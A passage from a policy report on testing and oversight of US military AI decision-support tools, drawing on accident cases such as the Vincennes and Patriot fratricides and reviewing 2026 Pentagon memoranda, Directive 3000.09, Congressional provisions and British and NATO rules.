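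The F-14 label probably came from a misdirected query. An operator left his transponder query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he may have received the code of a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner's track on the large shared screens. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had under four minutes in all to decide whether to fire.

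Shortly before Rogers fired, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. The small read-outs on the consoles showed it climbing, but the large screens could not display altitude in real time. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it. He testified about the men who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The crew trusted one another over a machine that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias.

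Fogarty never fully explained the false reports. His medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect to happen. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out range figures that listeners mistook for altitude. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites a later explanation. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was using for it. Soon afterwards 4474 belonged to a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked for the old number would have received that aircraft's data.

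Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between ships over the new track number, 4131. But his timeline records that a console on the *Vincennes* called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles. The aircraft then using that number was flying at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner was flying at about 380. The similar speeds support the later explanation but don't prove it.

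Aegis underwent operational testing before the accident, but in this report's terms the review took place in a weakened form. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had examined the tests before the shootdown and published their findings three weeks after it. As Ding recounts, the contractor's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one in service. In the trials at sea, crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of the next attack. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), which covered six weapon systems, found that DOT&E's oversight had minimal impact on major production decisions. In testimony that September, GAO added that the Pentagon often changed test plans after approval, which made the tests less realistic and favoured the system.

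The crew's preparation was also cut short. The navy pulled the *Vincennes* out of a fleet exercise in April 1988, and the ship sailed for the Gulf five days later, missing two exercises that normally preceded such a deployment. The crew trained on the way, and Fogarty judged them adequately prepared. In one exercise off the Philippines, they had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic, but they relied mainly on an encrypted code that identifies friendly military aircraft. Neither an airliner nor an Iranian fighter would send that code, so the exercise gave little practice in telling them apart.

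Rogers had also reorganised his team for the Gulf, which left an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the change was tactically sound but concluded in hindsight that it had removed a double check on reports of air threats.

On 8 June, less than a month before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, a British Airways flight obeyed an American warship's order to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. The American embassy apologised. The naval command first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June. An operator on the *Vincennes* consulted one on 3 July, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Each ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies, which was tuned to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

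The official account briefly repeated the crew's mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. It took the tapes to confirm that both statements were wrong.

Fogarty recommended giving the large screens an option to show altitude, making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft, and flying some target drones like airliners in exercises. Crowe also wanted designers to help captains separate crucial information from the rest. Neither man blamed the technology, and both held that Aegis had worked as designed. According to the Department of Defense report, the investigation found no negligence by American personnel, and the defense secretary ordered an administrative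 censure withdrawn.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. An AWACS, a radar plane whose crew directs other aircraft, was there partly to tell the fighters who else was flying. Snook developed his idea of practical drift from this accident.

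The fighter pilots queried the helicopters electronically and got no usable answer. The Black Hawks were sending the code for flights outside the zone because nobody had told their crews to use a different one inside it. A second, encrypted mode also failed to give a reliable reply, and investigators could not establish why. The AWACS screens had shown the helicopters as friendly earlier in the flight, and their signals reappeared in the final minutes, but nobody on the AWACS warned the fighter pilots. The lead pilot flew past and mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman reported seeing two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement.

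Several people and devices were supposed to catch an error, but their checks depended on one another. The pilots expected the AWACS crew to know about friendly aircraft, but the crew had no clear agreement about who was responsible for the helicopters. Standing orders required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, yet army helicopters regularly went in first, and the detailed schedule given to fighter pilots omitted the helicopters. Each piece of equipment could pass a routine check without revealing that the two services were using different codes. An exercise in which an F-15 queried a Black Hawk inside the zone might have revealed the mismatch.

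Defense Secretary William Perry attributed the accident to four failures: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, the task force had not integrated the helicopters into its operations, and the electronic identification did not work. The remedies were mainly changes to coordination, procedures and training. A decision-support tool that takes in data from several services could have the same problem if each service tests only its own part.

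### The Patriot fratricides

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot responded by firing at the battery, but no one was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding calculates that these incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war.

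Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed it was heading for them and, according to the British inquiry, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* adds that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that the battery apparently lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the attack. A different fault caused the loss of the F/A-18. When several Patriot radars followed the same aircraft at close quarters, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track.

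Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, the Patriot operators received incorrect output from their system. They accepted it, and had little information with which to challenge it.

The army had known about part of the problem. Operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the army used the system anyway, and nobody corrected the fault or added it to the operators' training. Training exercises had also shown that Patriot was poor at identifying friendly aircraft, and pilots disliked flying near its batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and was "puzzled" that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

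The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That would help only if operators had better information and more time. Some of the army's own researchers also came to doubt that the crews were the main problem. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns (Hawley, 2017). The project began by examining discipline and alertness and eventually covered 20 years of the system's development. As Ding recounts, the researchers warned against blaming operators too much and identified flawed early design concepts that were later difficult and expensive to correct.

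Hawley recalled that one early Patriot control panel was so sensitive an insect landing on it could change the settings. He had found this in user tests, but the army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway. The army later upgraded Patriot's software and adjusted its displays.

The cases suggest different remedies. The Patriot crews needed a way to recognise incorrect data, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had correct data and needed something to make them notice it. A rule that a human must approve each attack was already in force on the *Vincennes*, and it met neither need.

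### Accidents that begin in development

Ding, a political scientist, argues that research on military accidents starts too late in a system's life. Normal-accidents and high-reliability theories concentrate on what a military organisation does with a system once it is in service. By then, contractors and procurement officials have made many of the choices that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

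He mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model of development, in which a contractor writes requirements, designs the software, builds it, tests it and delivers it, in that order. Users see the software properly only near the end, when a confusing display may be too expensive to redesign. They may also use the system in ways its developers never considered. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's clock lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running that long.

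In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe was an engineer at RCA, the company that built the Aegis system used on the *Vincennes*. He had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalled screaming at his boss about it. RCA left the indicator out, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, sometimes on a scratch pad. RCA would send the navy its specification and get only one meeting of a few hours in response. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in Fogarty's 153-page report and none to RCA.

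A similar accident followed in 2017, when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The ship's navigation system let crew members at different stations take control of the steering, and it replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens. The captain had become used to running it in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he had not understood some of its automated functions during sea trials. Its developers had not consulted the navy's own human-factors specialists. In a navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for the software faced consequences.

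The argument explains well why a late test can find a fault and still change nothing. It is less convincing as a general explanation of accidents. Most military software of the period was developed through a waterfall process, probably including systems with good safety records, and Ding examines none of those. Jaffe was also recalling an old dispute after a famous disaster. GAO's evidence is stronger on this point because its auditors gathered it before the airliner was shot down.

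Ding doubts that better training would have helped much on the *Vincennes*, because even an excellent crew might have struggled with its displays. The *Sides* was a simpler ship without Aegis. Several of its sailors correctly saw the aircraft climbing, and its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. But unlike the *Vincennes*, the *Sides* was not in a gun battle or heeling over in a sharp turn at 30 knots, so comparing the two crews cannot separate the effect of the displays from that of stress.

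### Testing that continued under pressure

Ding's contrasting case is a planning tool, which resembles a modern decision-support system more closely than Aegis or Patriot does. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit. The operation moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days and soon involved more flights than the software could handle. When the tool began failing to load, Kessel Run's team deployed several fixes within 12 hours. They first tested the changes in a separate copy of the system, while liaison officers relayed what the planners needed.

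A check can evidently still be done under a severe deadline if the organisation has already built the means to do it quickly. An earlier air force modernisation programme, awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, still had limited contact with users a decade later. However, the praise for Kessel Run comes largely from its own staff and from the general who led the mission, and the case shows no independent tester with the power to halt a release. A scheduling error, which might have sent an aircraft to the wrong airfield, would also have been much less serious than attacking the wrong target. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates would suit nuclear command systems.

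The Pentagon made a comparable compromise with hardware when it bought the MRAP, a heavily armoured vehicle designed to protect troops from roadside bombs. In 2007, as bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. The Pentagon ordered vehicles from several manufacturers at once, tested their basic protection and driving performance early, and continued testing while factories built more and troops used those already delivered. It could therefore make changes when problems were found later, but many of the vehicles proved too heavy for Afghanistan's roads, and the Pentagon bought a lighter model.

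An MRAP's failures, like those of a cheap drone in Ukraine, were easy to see. Engineers could detonate a charge under a vehicle and inspect the damage, and a bomb attack in the field quickly showed whether the armour worked. The harm from waiting was also obvious, since soldiers were dying in less protected vehicles.

### Limits of the accident record

Accident investigators rarely examine the occasions when a poor display or a shortened exercise did no harm, so their reports cannot show how much a weakened review raises the risk. Even the Patriot figure of three incidents in 12 engagements comes from one short campaign. Hindsight also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were.

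An inquiry's remit also affects its findings. Investigators who ask whether a captain acted reasonably will learn a lot about the captain's conduct but may learn less about the automated system. Ding notes that military operators usually staff accident boards and may avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Governments may also publish little about an accident. New Lines Magazine doubted that the cause of a more recent friendly-fire incident over Kuwait would soon become public.

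All these cases are American, and none of the systems learned its behaviour from data. Engineers had written the rules Aegis and Patriot used to process tracks, and could in principle trace a wrong result to a particular rule or input. Fogarty's team could match many operators' button presses to the aircraft's recorded position, although the tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles. For a trained model, investigators would need the exact version in use and all the input it received, and might still be unable to explain why it nominated one lorry as a target and ignored another.

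## What the written rules require and how they changed

American rules on military AI come from Congress, the president and the Department of Defense. Officials can set aside a statute only if the statute allows it, but the department can waive or rewrite most of its own directives, manuals and strategies. Most checks on decision-support tools are department rules, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was able to change their standing with a six-page memorandum in January 2026.

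### The ethical principles and the plan to apply them

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in 2020, and only one of them, reliability, calls for testing. Another, governability, requires that people be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither principle specifies which office must examine a tool or what test result would keep it out of service.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks tried to turn the principles into tasks for particular offices. Her May 2021 memorandum listed six tenets: governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product's life cycle, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. A year later, the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) broke the tenets into numbered tasks and gave each an owner. For example, the CDAO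 had to write a framework for testing AI throughout its life, and the services had to find ways for users and developers to report concerns.

The pathway asked the CDAO only to "explore whether a review procedure is needed" for the ethics of warfighting capabilities, and to advise the deputy secretary on how a compulsory review might affect fielding dates. Sean Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that the strategy's drafters rejected a single ethical check before purchase or fielding and wanted attention to ethics at every stage instead. That makes sense for software that keeps changing, but such a continuing duty sets no date on which an official must approve or refuse a tool. An auditor would also struggle to tell when someone had neglected this duty.

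### Directive 3000.09 and the tools outside it

Directive 3000.09 has more force because it makes approval a condition of developing and fielding certain weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix a level, so what is appropriate can differ between a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone searching a town.

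The Department of Defense requires realistic testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it requires approval from three senior officials only for certain autonomous ones. The deputy secretary can waive that approval, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

These requirements do not apply to a typical decision-support tool. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain, the directive governs weapon systems and does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator, so the directive's testing rules apply if a missile launcher's own computer does this. A separate program at headquarters can do the same work and fall outside those rules. In the invented case of the lorry beside the barn, the directive might cover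 the guided rocket but would not cover the program that nominated the lorry.

The program still needs an authority to operate, and the department's test manuals may apply, depending on how the department buys it. But its role in choosing targets does not mean that a senior official has to approve it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to these tools. They want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, which would make it harder for responsibility to get lost among analysts, lawyers and commanders. They also want human operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Finally, they want the tools to keep readable logs of how they reached a recommendation, though these may be less useful than they sound because language models' explanations of themselves can be unreliable.

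*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes changing the definition to treat the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap for the most dangerous tools, but it would be unclear where the chain begins. A weather forecast influences an air strike, for example, but few people would want three senior officials to have to approve it. A workable definition might depend on whether the software proposes a particular person or object for attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

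### Whether a legal weapons review applies

Several Pentagon directives, including 5000.01 on acquisition and 2311.01 on the law of war, require the American military to review new weapons for legality. The directives refer to weapons and weapon systems, while Article 36 also covers a new "means or method of warfare". A means is usually a weapon or other equipment used to attack, and a method is how a force fights.

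Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend compulsory legal reviews of decision-support tools as means or methods of warfare. Their argument is strongest for software that nominates targets. If a headquarters attacks whichever targets the software ranks highest, the software has become part of how it fights, and the software's errors will recur across strikes. A lawyer advising on one strike sees only one nomination, so they cannot detect a pattern.

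The opposing view is that the law already applies to the people who approve each attack, whatever they used to decide. Armies have never sent maps, spreadsheets or intelligence summaries for weapons review, although errors in a map can also lead to civilian deaths. This argument holds as long as the person approving an attack can check the information independently, which nobody in the lorry case did.

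Lawyers reviewing the software would also need evidence from testers. To judge whether a commander could lawfully rely on the tool, they would have to know how often and in which terrain it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and whether its users notice. If officials waive the operational test, a legal review may still take place, but the lawyers will have little evidence to examine.

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that sets different review requirements for counter-drone weapons and other counter-drone equipment. It allows ten days for a weapon's legal review once the reviewers have the necessary information, and exempts non-weapons such as passive sensors from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule does not apply to decision-support tools in general, but most would count as non-weapons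 if officials took the same approach to them.

Some lawyers and ethicists hope to keep weapons reviews by making them quicker. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) start from the familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces can, and look for ways to improve the reviews.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

By 2026 the Trump administration was calling the Department of Defense the Department of War. In a memorandum issued on 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning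 to kill chain execution". An agent here is a program that carries out a series of steps on its own.

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate blockers to data sharing, authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and other policies that inhibit rapid fielding. Most commentators have taken this to mean that tests and approvals are themselves among the obstacles, as the words "other policies that inhibit" suggest. Read strictly, though, it means that officials should remove whatever prevents tests and approvals from happening, such as a shortage of data. Hegseth then asked officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

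Both the 2022 pathway and the January 2026 document asked officials to report barriers, but they described different ones. The 2022 pathway's examples were gaps in the infrastructure for tracing, auditing and analysing the risks of AI, which made checks harder to carry out. The 2026 document listed the checks themselves among the barriers to adoption.

Hegseth gave the under secretary for research and engineering a monthly Barrier Removal Board to deal with such cases. The board can waive requirements that only the department imposes, and it can send obstacles it lacks the power to remove upwards for immediate resolution. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, in a speech, called the group a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said that it could take problems to the deputy secretary.

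The under secretary who chairs the board also oversees the standards for developmental testing. An official who wants a thorough test and an official who wants the test removed would normally have to argue their case before someone else, but here one office has both jobs. The memorandum also does not require the board to record its reasons, consult the testers, give a waiver an end date or publish it.

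The board does not appear to have published any waivers as of early November 2026. It may have granted none, or many that it kept internal, so nobody outside the department can tell how many tests it has waived or whether any of them concerned a decision-support tool.

Hegseth also directed the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models could be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The directive requires suppliers and officials to make such deployment possible, but it does not order every unit to adopt every model or specify which tests should be done within the 30 days.

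This rule addresses a real problem. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and the Pentagon takes four months to approve one. By the time troops receive it, the company has released two successors. If the later models make fewer mistakes, the delay leaves troops using a more error-prone one. The rule removes old faults faster, but it also adds to the testers' work because each new model needs fresh tests.

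Hegseth's general judgement was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intended, but in an office memorandum could also mean agreement among departments. In the technical sense, his claim is very broad. Late delivery of a program that schedules lorry repairs may well do more harm than its errors. For a program that nominates people for attack, the comparison depends on how often the program is wrong and what its users would do without it, and the memorandum contains no evidence about either.

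In the speech, he also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. This definition omits the older requirements for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch the system off. The memorandum orders the CDAO to make all existing AI guidance agree with the new directives and requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", but it does not repeal the 2020 principles by name.

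The memorandum only partly fits Posen's theory of civilian intervention. Hegseth signed it weeks before the American campaign against Iran began, and he cited pressure from a technological race, not a looming defeat. War therefore cannot explain the initial change in the rules, although it may explain how officers later applied them.

### The president's memorandum and the targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the emphasis on speed to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had required agencies to assess and test certain high-impact uses of AI, though it too allowed waivers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first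 to speed of adoption first".

Unlike Hegseth's memorandum, the president's gives assurance a prominent place, as one of four "pillars" with adoption, adaptation and accountability. AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test it rigorously. The text defines these terms. Reliability, for example, is the ability to perform as required under given conditions, and robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions. A controllable system is one whose results people can monitor and correct.

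Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the president named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. The criticism is largely fair, but Trump did assign part of the work. The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Another order called for a plan that includes a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline for deploying new models to the president's memorandum. That deadline comes from Hegseth's January memorandum and does not appear in the public text of the president's.

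EPIC, an American privacy group, is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), where it considers the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights and civil liberties lip service. This criticism is easier to make because the memorandum creates no rights that a member of the public could enforce in court.

Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and there was no public sign of a new version by early November. The order's stated aims are to keep up with AI's capabilities and to respect the chain of command. It does not mention decision-support tools, which the directive leaves out. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary might manipulate systems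 into causing friendly fire or civilian harm, and which safeguards protected civilians in countries that host American forces. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive to specific weapons.

One of the president's waiver rules is stricter than any rule Hegseth wrote for the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive tests. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. An exception can last no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The administration could have applied the same time limit and reporting requirement to the board's test waivers.

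In April, with less publicity, the Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the services choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report based on a review of the document, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

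A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter concerns the future, so it does not necessarily conflict with that statement. If software began to initiate attacks, it would look much more like an autonomous weapon and might then fall under Directive 3000.09. The public cannot follow the change closely because the latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

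### What Congress has fixed

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains the main statutory duties on military AI, summarised by Courtney. Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI, covering threats such as tampering with a model or hiding malicious instructions in its input. Section 1513 requires a risk-based security framework. Section 1533 creates a cross-department team to assess AI models, with a framework for performance standards, testing procedures, security and ethical use due by June 2027. Other sections provide for protected environments for trying out AI and a steering committee on its future.

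The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties. But the duties mostly require the department to write policies and set up bodies, and Courtney describes none that makes a tool's use depend on passing an assessment. The department could meet every deadline and still field a program that no one had tested in the terrain where troops use it.

The schedule also favours speed, since Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations of his projects by July 2026, eleven months before the assessment framework is due. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore recommend funding more testing in the meantime. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline and made no statement about the projects' status, so the deadline is not evidence that the department moved quickly.

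Older law protects some reviews more firmly. Congress requires major weapons programmes to complete operational tests before full production, but software does not go into production in the ordinary sense, so this protection may never apply to it.

| Requirement | Main source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| An independent operational test office | Statute | Congress, though the secretary can affect its staffing |
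| AI security policy and assessment framework | Fiscal 2026 act | Congress |
| Detailed methods for operational tests of AI | Department manual | The department, including its Barrier Removal Board |
| Form of the authority to operate | Mostly department policy, under a general security statute | The department, as long as it meets the statute |
| Senior approval of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, in urgent military need |
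| American legal weapons review | Department directives | The department can change the procedure, but it remains bound by the law of war |
| Ethical principles | Department policy | The secretary |

The board's authority extends to "non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that phrase includes the procedure for legal weapons reviews, even though a waiver under Directive 3000.09 cannot remove the review itself. It is unclear whether the board would claim that power. The security approval combines law and policy. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires agencies to protect their systems, while executive rules determine most of the steps. If a department manual restates a statutory duty, waiving the manual does not cancel the duty.

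Congress has also considered requiring the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, with the reason and expected duration. The provision is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It would help legislators oversee autonomous weapons, but it would not apply if the Barrier Removal Board waived a test for target-nomination software, because the directive does not cover that software.

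The defense bill for fiscal 2027 was still unsettled in early October 2026. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly that would ensure humans retain authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval in July. A statute would prevent a new defense secretary from removing the requirement for human authority. It would not in itself require anyone to test the software that informs the decision. Human authority alone does not prevent mistakes, since the captain of the *Vincennes* had full authority when he fired on an airliner.

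The Senate committee's bill also includes Section 917, which could weaken independent testing. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that knows the technology well may test it faster and more realistically, but it would also be judging systems on which its budget and reputation depend. Only the Senate version contained the provision, which concerns autonomous systems more than software at headquarters.

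### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936*, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. JSP stands for Joint Service Publication, the ministry's usual form for internal policy. The directive covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to decision-support tools whether or not lawyers consider them a means of warfare. It puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Project teams have to consider ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers for responsible AI oversee the work in their parts of the ministry.

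This would prevent the gap in Directive 3000.09, at least on paper. But *JSP 936* is ministry policy, just as the American directive is department policy, so a future government could change it without a vote in Parliament. The legal weapons review has a firmer basis in Britain, which has ratified Additional Protocol I and is bound by Article 36. The same doubt remains, though, about whether the review covers software that only ranks targets.

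NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. The reliability principle closely follows the American one in wording, with well-defined uses and testing over the system's whole life. NATO added that the testing should include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". In 2022 it set up a Data and AI Review Board to help put the principles into practice, including through a certification standard.

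The principles are political commitments, and NATO cannot force a member to repeat a test. Members also buy many of the same products. If the United States shortens a test, a smaller ally that relies on American results may have a weaker review too, even if its own rules have not changed. An ally with its own testers could ask for the data and repeat the trial on its own terrain.

### Whether oversight became a negotiable exception

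*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal comment published by George Washington University in 2026, argues that Hegseth's memorandum turned governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". Before January, programmes had to justify skipping a test, but now testers who insist on one may have to justify the delay. The comment also criticises the memorandum for making "model objectivity" a primary criterion for purchases without telling contracting officers how to measure it, and for leaving the government to manage risks that suppliers' usage limits had helped to contain.

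Its most persuasive argument is that retirements, buyouts and job cuts have removed many of the officials who would have to judge whether a waiver is safe. Discretion can help when an experienced official sees that a particular test adds nothing. If that official has left, a waiver is just as easy to sign, but perhaps nobody will notice that the waived test was the only one to examine the tool's false alarms.

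The comment analyzes the rules and the workforce, and it does not identify a harmful waiver. Officials could be using the board mainly to eliminate duplicate forms, but without published decisions, neither the board's critics nor its supporters can show whether they are.

Complaints about the old procedures predate Hegseth. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified 13 internal barriers to innovation in areas including security, acquisition and information technology, and made 17 recommendations. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the new approach but call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. They object that the department did not add evaluators, legal staff and testing facilities as it made it easier to bring in more models. They also argue that compressed testing may defeat its purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will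 learn to distrust it and work around it.

Courtney, who gives the most specific account of the delays, reports that an authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. The army often needs a separate assessment for each setting, so approval for its office network does not cover equipment in the field. Each service also sets its own standards of evidence. If the air force had tested AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, navy testers would not even have to read the air force's results.

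Some of that repeated testing is wasteful, but some is needed because an engine at sea is exposed to salt, different loads and different maintenance habits. Security results usually transfer more easily than performance results. A fault in how a program stores passwords exists in every service that uses it, whereas a vision model's accuracy changes with the terrain. A policy that lets many users rely on one result is therefore safer for a security approval, known as an "authority to operate", than for an operational test.

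Courtney proposes three levels of certification. Low-risk office software would go through automated checks in 72 hours. Tools that support missions, including aids for intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review in which one armed service starts from another's evidence. Targeting software and autonomous weapons would need a full "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. He would also require testers to attack each model, since a program can perform well in an ordinary trial and still be easy for an enemy to deceive.

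Courtney's categories are better than giving every program the same delay, but a decision-support platform can move from one category to another. A program may enter service to summarise reports, which would put it in the 15-day category, and later gain a function that nominates targets. It would need to move up a level before anyone used that function. Courtney acknowledges that he has not estimated the cost and that the services may resist a joint board. If the board misses its own deadlines in its first 18 months, he would return its powers to the services. That would discourage delay, but it could also encourage the board to approve a doubtful tool to meet a deadline.

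DOT&E's 2024 manual for operational tests of AI already contains much of what a quick but serious review would need. According to Courtney, it requires test data independent of the contractor's training data, and processes to detect when a fielded system's performance changes. Testers who prepare such data in advance can reuse it on each new version. This preparation requires money and staff before an urgent request arrives, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot provide either by waiving a rule.

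### Faster approvals after the January memorandum

The department's later orders still require some checks. A software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats code written by AI as unverified and requires human review of changes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* explains that the instruction connects operational evaluations to the automated process that builds and delivers software. Testers could then examine updates as they appear, without waiting for a finished product. These rules mainly concern how teams write and deliver software.

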